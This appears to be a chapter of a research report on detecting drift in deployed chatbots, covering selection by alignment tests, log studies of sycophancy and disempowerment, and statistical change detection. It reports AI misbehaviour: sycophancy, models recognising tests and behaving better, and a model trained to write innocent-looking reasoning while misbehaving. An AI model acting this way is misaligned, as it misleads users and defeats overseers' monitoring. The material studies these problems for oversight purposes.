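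### When the test decides what survives

A mandatory test adds its own selection pressure because it favours any trait that helps a model pass. Suppose regulators test 100 models, half of them safe, with a test that passes every safe model and catches 80% of the unsafe ones. Sixty models pass, ten of them unsafe, so the unsafe share falls from 50% to 17%. If companies then build close copies of those sixty, the same test catches none of the unsafe ones, because they are copies of models it failed to detect. The test still keeps out models with the faults it was designed to find.

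Eicher (2026) simulates a more detailed version in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the model's score in an alignment test and another for its true value to the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value. Models with higher scores have more descendants in the next generation, and true value has no direct effect on which models reproduce.

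The correlation between score and value, *ρ*, measures how good the test is. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*) / 2*π*

This gives 25% when the test is unrelated to value, 17% at a correlation of 0.5 and 10% at 0.8. After selection with an unrelated test, the share was 35%, because selecting for high scores removed harmful beliefs that scored badly and kept those that scored well. With a perfect test, the share was zero. Relying more heavily on the scores made populations settle faster but hardly changed where they ended up.

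A later version draws beliefs from three groups, one of which is harmful but scores as well on average as the beneficial group. When the harmful group supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, 32% of the final ones were deceptive. This comparison overstates the rise because the final figure also counts harmful, high-scoring beliefs from the other two groups. The harmful group was bound to pass the test because its scores did not distinguish it from the beneficial one.

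Eicher then allowed mutations, which replace some inherited beliefs with random ones, much as further training might alter a new model. Under strong selection, the average test score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. The average true value stayed slightly below zero, so anyone who saw only the scores would have wrongly concluded that the models were getting much better.

Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not solve the problem by itself, and true value fell. Making the test a better guide to value reduced deception but also lowered scores, which companies might resist. Combining both measures with mutation worked best. Deceptive beliefs were nearly nine percentage points lower than in the basic simulation, true value was higher, and scores were about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

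The simulation shows how selection by test score can favour hidden faults, but not how common those faults are in real models. The simulated beliefs are independent of each other, and no model is penalised for harm it causes after passing. Real companies can lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw a product. Lawsuits correct for some of the faults that tests miss, because they depend on harm rather than a score. But someone must first connect the harm to the chatbot, which is much easier after months of recorded conversations about suicide than after one medical answer without a warning.

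## What can conversation logs and model family trees show?

Deployment logs are a company's records of real conversations between users and a deployed system. They contain both sides' messages, usually with details such as the date, the model version and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so its logs include many kinds of request that no launch test covers. A slow change in the answers should leave traces in the logs even if nobody thought to test for it.

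Outsiders can rarely look for those traces, because the logs contain what users tell chatbots about their illnesses, quarrels and business plans, and competitors could learn a good deal from them about a company's customers. Many researchers therefore use public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users got free access to chatbots in return for letting researchers record their conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that both collections differ from ordinary use of Claude. WildChat has many requests for image-generator prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M has more conversations that test what models can and will do.

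Some researchers ask users to donate their chats. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using OpenAI's categories so that the results can be compared with the company's. People who agree to share their chats may differ from those who refuse. OpenAI publishes totals from its full logs, and *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) extends them to September 2026. These totals describe who uses ChatGPT and for what, so they can show changes in its users but not in its answers.

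### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic studies its logs with Clio, a system in which language models read the conversations so that people don't have to. One model extracts a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio then converts each topic description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close. Another model writes a title and summary for each group. Finally, Clio sorts thousands of narrow groups into a few dozen broad ones.

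Clio is designed to remove private information at several stages. Its models are told to leave out private details when they describe conversations and groups. It discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model deletes summaries that still reveal something private. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries of 5,000 conversations, though they accept that no single safeguard is perfect. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways of extracting private information from such summaries despite these protections.

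In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysts can study behaviour as well as topics by having a model record whether each answer was, for example, a refusal or flattery. Clio is much less useful for rare behaviour because it leaves out groups below a minimum size. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a dangerous answer that appeared in only 20 would not show up in the results. For safety work, a few authorised staff at Anthropic can run Clio without that minimum and trace the results to accounts. The published results leave out business customers.

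### When the users change and the model doesn't

How often a chatbot is sycophantic depends on what people ask about. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People asking about relationships were more likely to object to Claude's first answer, and Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when users objected.

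When rates differ this much between topics, a change in what people ask can look like a change in the model. Suppose a chatbot gives unearned praise in 10% of work chats and 30% of personal chats, and personal chats make up 20% of use. The overall rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

If personal chats grow to 40% of use, it becomes

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

The logs now contain more unearned praise, but the model is the same.

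Shifts of this size happen. Gizmodo reports that the share of ChatGPT use unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. At the rates in the example, that change alone would raise unearned praise from 20.6% to 24.6%. Users can also move to a product that the figures don't cover. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) excludes its coding agent, Codex, which is probably taking over some technical work from ChatGPT. If programmers leave ChatGPT, personal conversations will make up a larger share of those that remain.

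Analysts usually correct for this by calculating a separate rate for each kind of request and then combining the rates in a fixed mix. In the example, keeping the original mix of 80% work and 20% personal chats gives an overall rate of 14% in both periods. If the rate in personal chats had also risen, from 30% to 35%, the raw figure would rise from 14% to 20%, but the reweighted figure would reach only 15%. Five of the six points would come from the change in use.

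Even the remaining percentage point might not come from a change in the model. For example, half of the personal chats might originally have been small talk, with praise in 20% of them, and half about break-ups, with praise in 40%. If break-ups grew to three quarters of personal chats, the overall rate for these chats would rise from 30% to 35% even if the model stayed the same. Narrower categories would reveal this shift, but each would contain fewer conversations, and new kinds of request would have no earlier rate to compare with.

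Reweighting to a fixed mix of requests can also hide an effect of the model's behaviour, because that behaviour partly determines the mix. A warmer model, for example, may attract people who want to talk about their lives.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The log study most relevant to selection is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. (This is not the Sharma who studied medical disclaimers.) They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed that a user was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote every message for a user's courtship, and the user appeared to send them unchanged.

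The team calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

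Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. False beliefs usually came from Claude agreeing with what users already thought, and seldom from invented facts.

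Other log studies give rates for a single period. Platformer reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal intent and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. These figures do not measure how ChatGPT responds to those users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis of chat logs from psychologically harmed users that found high rates of sycophantic messages. The analysis cannot show how common such messages are among users in general because it selected people who had come to harm.

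Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for a trend in 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over this period, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

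The new models may have contributed, but the rise took several months, and a change caused only by a release should appear more suddenly. High-risk subjects such as mental health also made up a growing share of the rated conversations. That cannot explain the whole trend, because the rates rose within those subjects too. However, users showed more signs of distress, so conversations about mental health in late 2025 may have differed from those a year earlier, like the break-ups in the example.

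The people giving ratings may have changed as well. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer users click thumbs-down over them, and other conversations make up more of the sample. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% to 83.6%. If this came entirely from fewer complaints about mistakes, every other kind of conversation's share of the sample would grow by about a tenth, so a rate of 4% would become 4.4%. This could explain a small rise but not a large one. The team does not attribute the trend to any single cause.

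Changes in users can't affect the results of tests with fixed prompts. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used such tests and found no substantial trend towards more flattery or agreement over time. But sycophancy is only one part of disempowerment, and fixed prompts may miss what happens in conversations with dozens of messages.

### What users rewarded

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds and similar across subjects. Users gave above-average ratings even when the transcript showed that they had adopted a false belief. They gave much lower ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and the transcript showed signs such as regret. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, could therefore reinforce harms that users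 don't notice.

These ratings do not prove that users preferred the harmful part, because people rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. Someone in distress might appreciate hours of attention and give a thumbs-up despite the bad advice.

High-risk subjects also tended to be most popular in the months when their disempowerment rates were highest, with a correlation of 0.92 for mental health. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that rise over the same fourteen months will be correlated. Software's correlation was −0.92, as expected for a subject whose share of conversations was falling.

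A more direct experiment tested whether Anthropic's training would favour such answers. The team wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each one 32 times. The team then selected the best answers using a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting by its scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

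Users' raw ratings tended to favour disempowerment, but this preference model did not strongly reproduce that tendency. This is evidence against strong selection at this stage of Anthropic's training. A slight preference could still add up over many releases, and the experiment could have missed one because the model that classified the answers was inconsistent.

Logs can also help a company reverse a trend. After finding high sycophancy in relationship advice, Anthropic created training scenarios for Claude Opus 4.7 based on the ways users had objected. It then gave the new model parts of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Many other things changed between the two models, so the company does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement.

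### Two million models and their parents

Conversation logs don't show which earlier models a model came from, but Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, has records that do. Developers there often take a published model, train it further and upload the result with a tag naming the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collects the descriptions of 1.86 million models and uses these tags to reconstruct family trees. One tree starts with an IBM language model and contains 146 descendants over five generations.

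Laufer and his co-authors compared the models' descriptions, which list things like licence, language and task, to see what the models inherited. They scored two models as more similar the more terms their descriptions shared, with rare terms counting for more. Models in the same family were more alike than models picked at random, but siblings (models with the same parent) were more alike than parent and child. If changes were random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would have its own set of changes while a parent and child would differ by only one set, so the siblings must have changed in similar ways.

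Three of these shared changes stand out:

| Trait | Direction of change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | From commercial or restrictive terms to more open ones, sometimes against the parent's terms |
| Language | From many languages to a few, most often English |
| Documentation | To about half the length, with more text that software had generated |

About 15% of child models had a different licence from their parent model. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the twenty most common licences that matched 94% of the main directions of change between them. An order chosen to fit the data will always match more than half, but 94% is far too high for random changes. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action, and that there is a strong market for English-language models.

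None of these trends is behavioural drift. A licence is a legal document, and the documentation shows how much developers chose to write. The language tag is closest to a behaviour, but records only what the developer claims the model supports. A model with only an English tag may still answer in Spanish, because it inherited its parent's weights. Some of the similarity between siblings could also come from software that fills in their descriptions automatically. Researchers would have to give parent and child models the same requests to find inherited behaviour.

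The trends are also not evidence of selection, because they compare each child with its parent and not with its rivals. Suppose 50 English-only models and 50 multilingual ones have two children each. All the children of the English-only models stay English-only, and 15% of the multilingual models' children become English-only. The English-only share rises from 50% to 57.5% without selection, which would require one type to have more children than the other. Researchers could check for such a difference in the Hugging Face records, at least for models whose developers named the parent. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish comparable family trees.

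### Learning from other models' writing

Models can also inherit behaviour from models outside their family tree by training on text those models wrote. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a survey of 900,000 English web pages first found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-written text. If one company's models write most of this text, everyone else's models might come to resemble them.

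To test this, Liu and Han used eight small open models from six organisations. In each of five generations, all eight models continued short passages of human writing, and the researchers mixed the results into a pool of 2,100 texts. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on the whole pool and used these copies to write the next pool. In the basic version of the experiment, every model wrote an equal share, 12.5%. In other versions, one model, Phi-2, wrote 28%, 50% or 90%.

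The models' style changed steadily and together. When each model wrote an equal share of the pool, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words, while other words grew longer. The other models did not move closer to Phi-2 as its share grew. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, they ended up further from it than with equal shares.

Phi-2 mainly slowed the change. When it wrote 90% of the pool, the models were about two and a half generations behind those in the equal-share version, and at 50% they were about one generation behind. Qwen3-1.7B did not slow the others when it wrote half the pool. Liu and Han suggest that Phi-2 did because its own style changed slowly. The models' style also changed 42% less when fresh human text replaced half of a pool in which Phi-2 had written 50%.

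The direction of change came from a setting shared by all eight models, a penalty for reusing words. This penalty falls most heavily on the words people repeat most, such as "the" and "of". Over the generations these words became less common, but they became more common when Liu and Han removed the penalties. The models, which came from six organisations, had therefore drifted the same way without competing with one another or being chosen by anyone. A similar trend among commercial chatbots could easily be mistaken for the effect of market pressure.

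The experiment may understate how much a dominant supplier can influence other models. Each generation started from the original weights, so Phi-2's influence could not build up in the other models. In earlier work by Vu and colleagues, models that kept their weights over fifteen generations did become more alike. Commercial models are also far larger, and their developers choose which text to train on.

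## How can a change in a deployed model's behaviour be detected?

Liu and Han ran their eight models themselves, so they could count the words in every output. Someone testing a commercial chatbot for changes can usually only send it questions and compare the answers with earlier ones. Because the answers vary even when the model stays the same, the tester needs a way to distinguish a real change from random variation.

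### Measuring a change

The tester starts with a fixed set of questions and keeps everything else the same, including the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the interface. To track medical warnings, for example, the tester might write several hundred medical questions, send them to the old version, and later send the same ones to the new version. A model may give a warning on one attempt and omit it on the next, so it helps to ask each question several times.

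The tester then compares the two versions question by question, because some questions draw a warning far more often than others. Suppose half the questions draw a warning 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A comparison that gave each version its own random set of questions would need almost three times as many answers to be as precise as one that gave both versions the same set.

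A null test measures how much a model's results vary when the model hasn't changed. The tester sends all the questions to the same version twice and compares the results. If two runs of one version differ by three percentage points, a three-point gap between versions is little evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

The last step is to work out the smallest change the test could have detected. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real change of a given size four times out of five. They also usually accept a 5% significance level, at which an unchanged model causes a false alarm one time in twenty. If the two versions show the behaviour at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent answers needed from each is

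*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To tell a warning rate of 10% from one of 13%, the tester needs

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

With only 500 answers per version, the test would miss this change about two times out of three.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to six rewordings of the same question are not. Kaplan found that this dependence could triple the variance of a comparison. The tester would then need about 5,300 answers per version instead of 1,770.

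Detecting a change in a rare behaviour takes even larger samples. Telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per version. Anthropic's researchers found a severe risk of false beliefs in about one Claude conversation in 1,300, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 31,000 conversations from each period. Instead of collecting samples this large, testers often write questions that provoke the behaviour. This raises the rate and makes changes easier to see, but the results may not match ordinary use.

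### The GPT-4 comparison of 2023

The best-known early attempt to measure changes in a deployed model's behaviour is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and took this result as confirmation.

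But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were mostly guessing, and that only the default guess had changed.

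Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is what one would expect from a model that almost always answers "composite", but the March score suggests some real skill. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Chen and colleagues picked composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with such small factors. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites, such as even numbers, but guessed "prime" for hard ones.

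The coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs passed, compared with 52% for the earlier version. The test had 50 problems, so this increase from 26 to 35 could be chance, but the fall from 26 to 5 in programs that ran as delivered is too large to be chance.

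Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behaviour). GPT-4's behaviour clearly changed, as the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June, but the comparison does not show that it lost any capability. Changes in format also matter, because software that automatically ran code written by GPT-4 would have stopped working in June even if the code itself had improved.

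As a small null test, Chen and colleagues also asked the same version of GPT-3.5 the opinion questions twice, and at most 7.0% of its answers differed. Between the March and June versions, 27% changed, far more than noise would explain. An average can hide such changes. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

Measurements from two dates are not enough to show a trend, so *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them every day. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found were less than 5%.

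### The same name, two months apart

OpenAI labelled the March and June versions of GPT-4 with their dates, so users could see that they were different. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the developer service in August and October 2025. The model had the same name both times, gpt-5-chat-latest, although its ratio of harmful to helpful behaviour, roughly ten to one in August, had reversed by October.

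A change in the test is an unlikely explanation. The August results came from an existing benchmark, but Kirgis and colleagues reused the same 14 opening prompts and the same dated snapshot of GPT-5 as the grader. A change in procedure should also have affected GPT-4o's results, but these hardly changed between the two dates, so GPT-4o served as a rough substitute for a null test.

The size of the reversal is less certain. The human graders and the AI grader agreed on its direction, but in the October conversations the human graders found about 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour, while the AI grader found roughly ten times as much. With data from only two dates, it is also impossible to tell whether the model changed in one update or several.

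The results may not apply to people who used ChatGPT itself. In October, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer service as in the chat interface, and referred users to outside help about 40 times less often. Someone who monitors only the developer service could therefore miss a change in ChatGPT, or report one that its users never experience.

### A calibrated instrument

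Kaplan, of Stanford University, points out that none of these studies reported the smallest change it could detect. Laboratories test a scale before relying on it by weighing the same object twice, checking the scale against known weights and recording its precision. In October 2026, Kaplan applied the same procedure to language models.

The basic unit is a stem, a question designed to reveal one tendency, such as whether the model would accept being shut down by its operator. Each stem has six paraphrases. Kaplan wrote 30 stems about accepting oversight and 30 about self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs. Another 35 questions, without paraphrases, are requests for help with something harmful. Another language model labels each answer as aligned or not. The analysis treats each stem as one independent piece of evidence, so paraphrases do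 not inflate the sample size.

Kaplan used known amounts of harmful training data instead of known weights. Kaplan trained two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, with the share of subtly harmful answers ranging from none to all. Each result was compared with the same model trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of further training. This control mattered because training on correct advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 for Qwen with its reasoning switched off.

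For the null test, each model answered every question twice in each of 40 configurations. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in two of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The labelling model caused 2% to 16% of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models' answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better labelling model.

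The smallest detectable change was 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the sample-size formula. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a result. On self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many stems.

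A test that finds no significant change may be too weak to detect one, so Kaplan reports how large a change could still be present. With reasoning on, Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice was within about 3 points of the version trained on correct advice. For Llama trained on correct advice, the test could not rule out a change of 5 points from the original model.

Reasoning before answering hid most of the damage to Qwen. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest. It also shows the share of new medical questions that received harmful advice.

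| Harmful share of training | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the change in self-interest became detectable only at 90%. A company that tested the model only with reasoning on could approve it, then expose users to the change by shortening or disabling reasoning to save money.

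With 75% harmful training data, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift in the model's self-interest, reducing the measured shift from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, replacing the reasoning with repeated dots reduced it from 23 points to 15, though that drop could be noise. The model was rarely disguising bad intentions, since less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training may mainly have changed direct answers because the examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect again.

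A single overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run on seven tendencies, Qwen's average after fully harmful training fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new stems to check this result, because the largest change in a small trial is likely to be an overestimate.

People with access to the weights can also look for changes inside the model. Qwen's internal signs of power-seeking rose with the dose of harmful training content, even when reasoning kept the change out of its answers. But training on correct advice alone moved this signal about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the answers less aligned. A shift in an internal signal therefore does not by itself show that the model has become more harmful.

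Kaplan made all these changes deliberately, in two small models, and did not test any company's updates. Readings of the same model on different servers also varied by up to about three points, which is as large as the smallest change the instrument could detect when reasoning was on.

### Is it still the same model?

A behavioural test can find a change only in something that somebody thought to ask about. Another kind of test checks whether a service's answers have changed at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the general method. The tester collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, for example one from last month and one from today, and measures how often pairs of answers have the same character in the same position. If one model wrote both sets, answers should be as similar between the sets as within them:

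distance = similarity within set A + similarity within set B − 2 × similarity between A and B

To see whether the distance could be due to chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random sets and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the two original sets probably came from different models. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test caught known alterations at a median rate of 77.4%.

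Gao and colleagues applied this test to 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. One possible reason is quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

Later work found weaknesses in the method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method caught quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often hardly more than the 5% expected by chance. Running the same model with different software could also make it look like another model. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues, which checks where a service's words rank among the predictions of a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders can use it only for models whose weights they can download.

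*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method of continuous monitoring. The method sends a model the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens of its reply. The probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the method compares their averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of further training. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year at six of the providers.

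Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reveal these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore use only the text of the answers. They look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can then decide between them. The setting that controls randomness, called temperature, makes this effect stronger when it is low. If the model scores one token *d* points higher than the other, the chance of choosing it is

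1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, raising *d* from 0 to 0.05 increases that chance from 50% to 99.3%. If one token already leads by two points, the same change has no visible effect. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only text, and the team demonstrated it on 131 services.

Chauvin and colleagues also cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that reduced the quality of Claude's answers. Nobody detected the faults for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Faults like these are not drift, but they show that a company can miss a change in its own product.

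After a change, the tester may need to find new near-tied prompts. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by giving every model the same fixed set of prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) extends identity testing to AI agents by comparing which tools they choose.

Identity tests cannot show whether a change matters to users. New chips or a software update can set off an alarm, and Gao and colleagues found only a moderate connection between distance and differences in coding accuracy. Identity tests are most useful for deciding when to repeat the slower behavioural tests. Identity tests add little when a company openly replaces one model with another, because the change is already known.

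### Adding up small changes

Slow drift can pass every release check. Suppose each new version of a chatbot flatters users slightly more than the last, by a quarter of a standard error on the company's test. If the company compares each version only with its predecessor, it will raise an alarm only slightly more often than if the model had not changed. But the eighth update will be two standard errors above the original version, which is just enough to be statistically significant.

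The simplest remedy is to keep the original version as a fixed baseline. A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, goes further by combining readings that are too weak to count individually:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − *k*)

Here *x* is the number of standard errors by which the latest reading exceeds the baseline, and *k* is a small allowance for noise. *S* starts at zero and never falls below it. To detect a decline, such as fewer medical warnings, the tester instead measures how far the reading lies below the baseline.

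Suppose *k* is 0.5, the alarm goes off when *S* passes 4, and every reading is one standard error above the baseline. None of these readings is significant on its own, since that would take 1.96 standard errors. But *S* grows by 0.5 with each reading, so it reaches 4 at the eighth and passes it at the ninth. Real readings vary, so the alarm might go off a little earlier or later.

If the model never changes, these settings produce a false alarm about once in every 340 readings. A company that checks 50 behaviours once a month would get one about every seven months, so it should repeat the test with new questions before acting on an alarm.

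The baseline must be accurate too. If chance made it one standard error too low, readings of an unchanged model would average one standard error too high, and the alarm would go off after about nine readings. The tester can reduce this risk by collecting many more answers for the baseline than for later readings. Saving the answers themselves is also important, because outsiders can't retest a model after the company retires it.

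### What the tests can miss

A model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose two versions both flatter users in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when they recognise a test. If the older version recognises 20% of the test questions and the newer one 50%, the company would report a fall in flattery from 8% to 5%, even though users are flattered as often as before.

Two AI judges scored Kaplan's questions on how much they looked like a test, giving them about 6 out of 7. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests did not shift more or less than answers to the others, which suggests that recognising a test had little effect on those results. A model could still be deliberately hiding a change, however. Kaplan cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.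 Questions taken from real conversations, such as the recent ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI replays, should be harder to recognise as tests.

Reading a model's written reasoning might reveal problems that its answers don't show, but training can make the reasoning less informative. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever a second model detected misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

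A change in the judge can also look like a change in the model. Kaplan's labelling model recognised 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice. If 10% of a model's answers contained such advice, the measured rate would be 7.7%. With a new judge that recognised 90%, the measured rate would be 9%, even though the tested model was the same. Testers can avoid this by using a fixed snapshot as the judge, or by regrading the old answers with the new judge.

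Using the same judge to grade both versions still leaves some errors. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel out, but a judge that misses 23% of harmful answers also understates any increase by 23%. The test will also miss any change in behaviour of a kind that the judge never recognises.

All these methods assume that the model stays the same during testing. That is usually true today, because a deployed model's weights do not change as people talk to it. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) considers systems that would keep learning from their users. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant learns from complaints about refusals. Most people who complain have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually refuses less, including when it should refuse. The essay notes that leading models do not yet learn this way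 at scale.

Even a null test would be difficult for a system that keeps learning after deployment, because the model could change between the two rounds of questions. Oxford AIGI suggests setting limits on how far a system may move from its tested state, retesting it if it exceeds them, and keeping detailed records of what it has learned. Testing more often would help only up to a point, since the system might learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer.

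## How can selection be told apart from decisions and side effects?

A test can show that chatbots flatter users more than they did a year ago without showing whether the cause was a decision, a side effect, selection among updates, or users moving to more flattering products. These causes leave different evidence, but most of it is in companies' private records.

### Dividing a trend in two

The Price equation, which Hendrycks applied to AI, separates the change that comes from some variants gaining ground from the change that happens within the variants. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, applied it mainly to genes but also mentioned students taking a course. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass, the average IQ of those who complete the course will be higher than that of those who started, although nobody's IQ has changed. A second term covers courses that do change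 students' IQs. In modern notation the full equation is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*

For chatbots, *z* can be the share of a product's answers that contain unearned praise, and *z̄* is its average over all products. The growth factor *w* is a product's use at the end of the period divided by its use at the start, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Δ*z* is the change in one product's share, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average. E is an average weighted by each product's use at the start. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* × *z* minus *w̄* × *z̄*.

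Suppose three assistants share the market:

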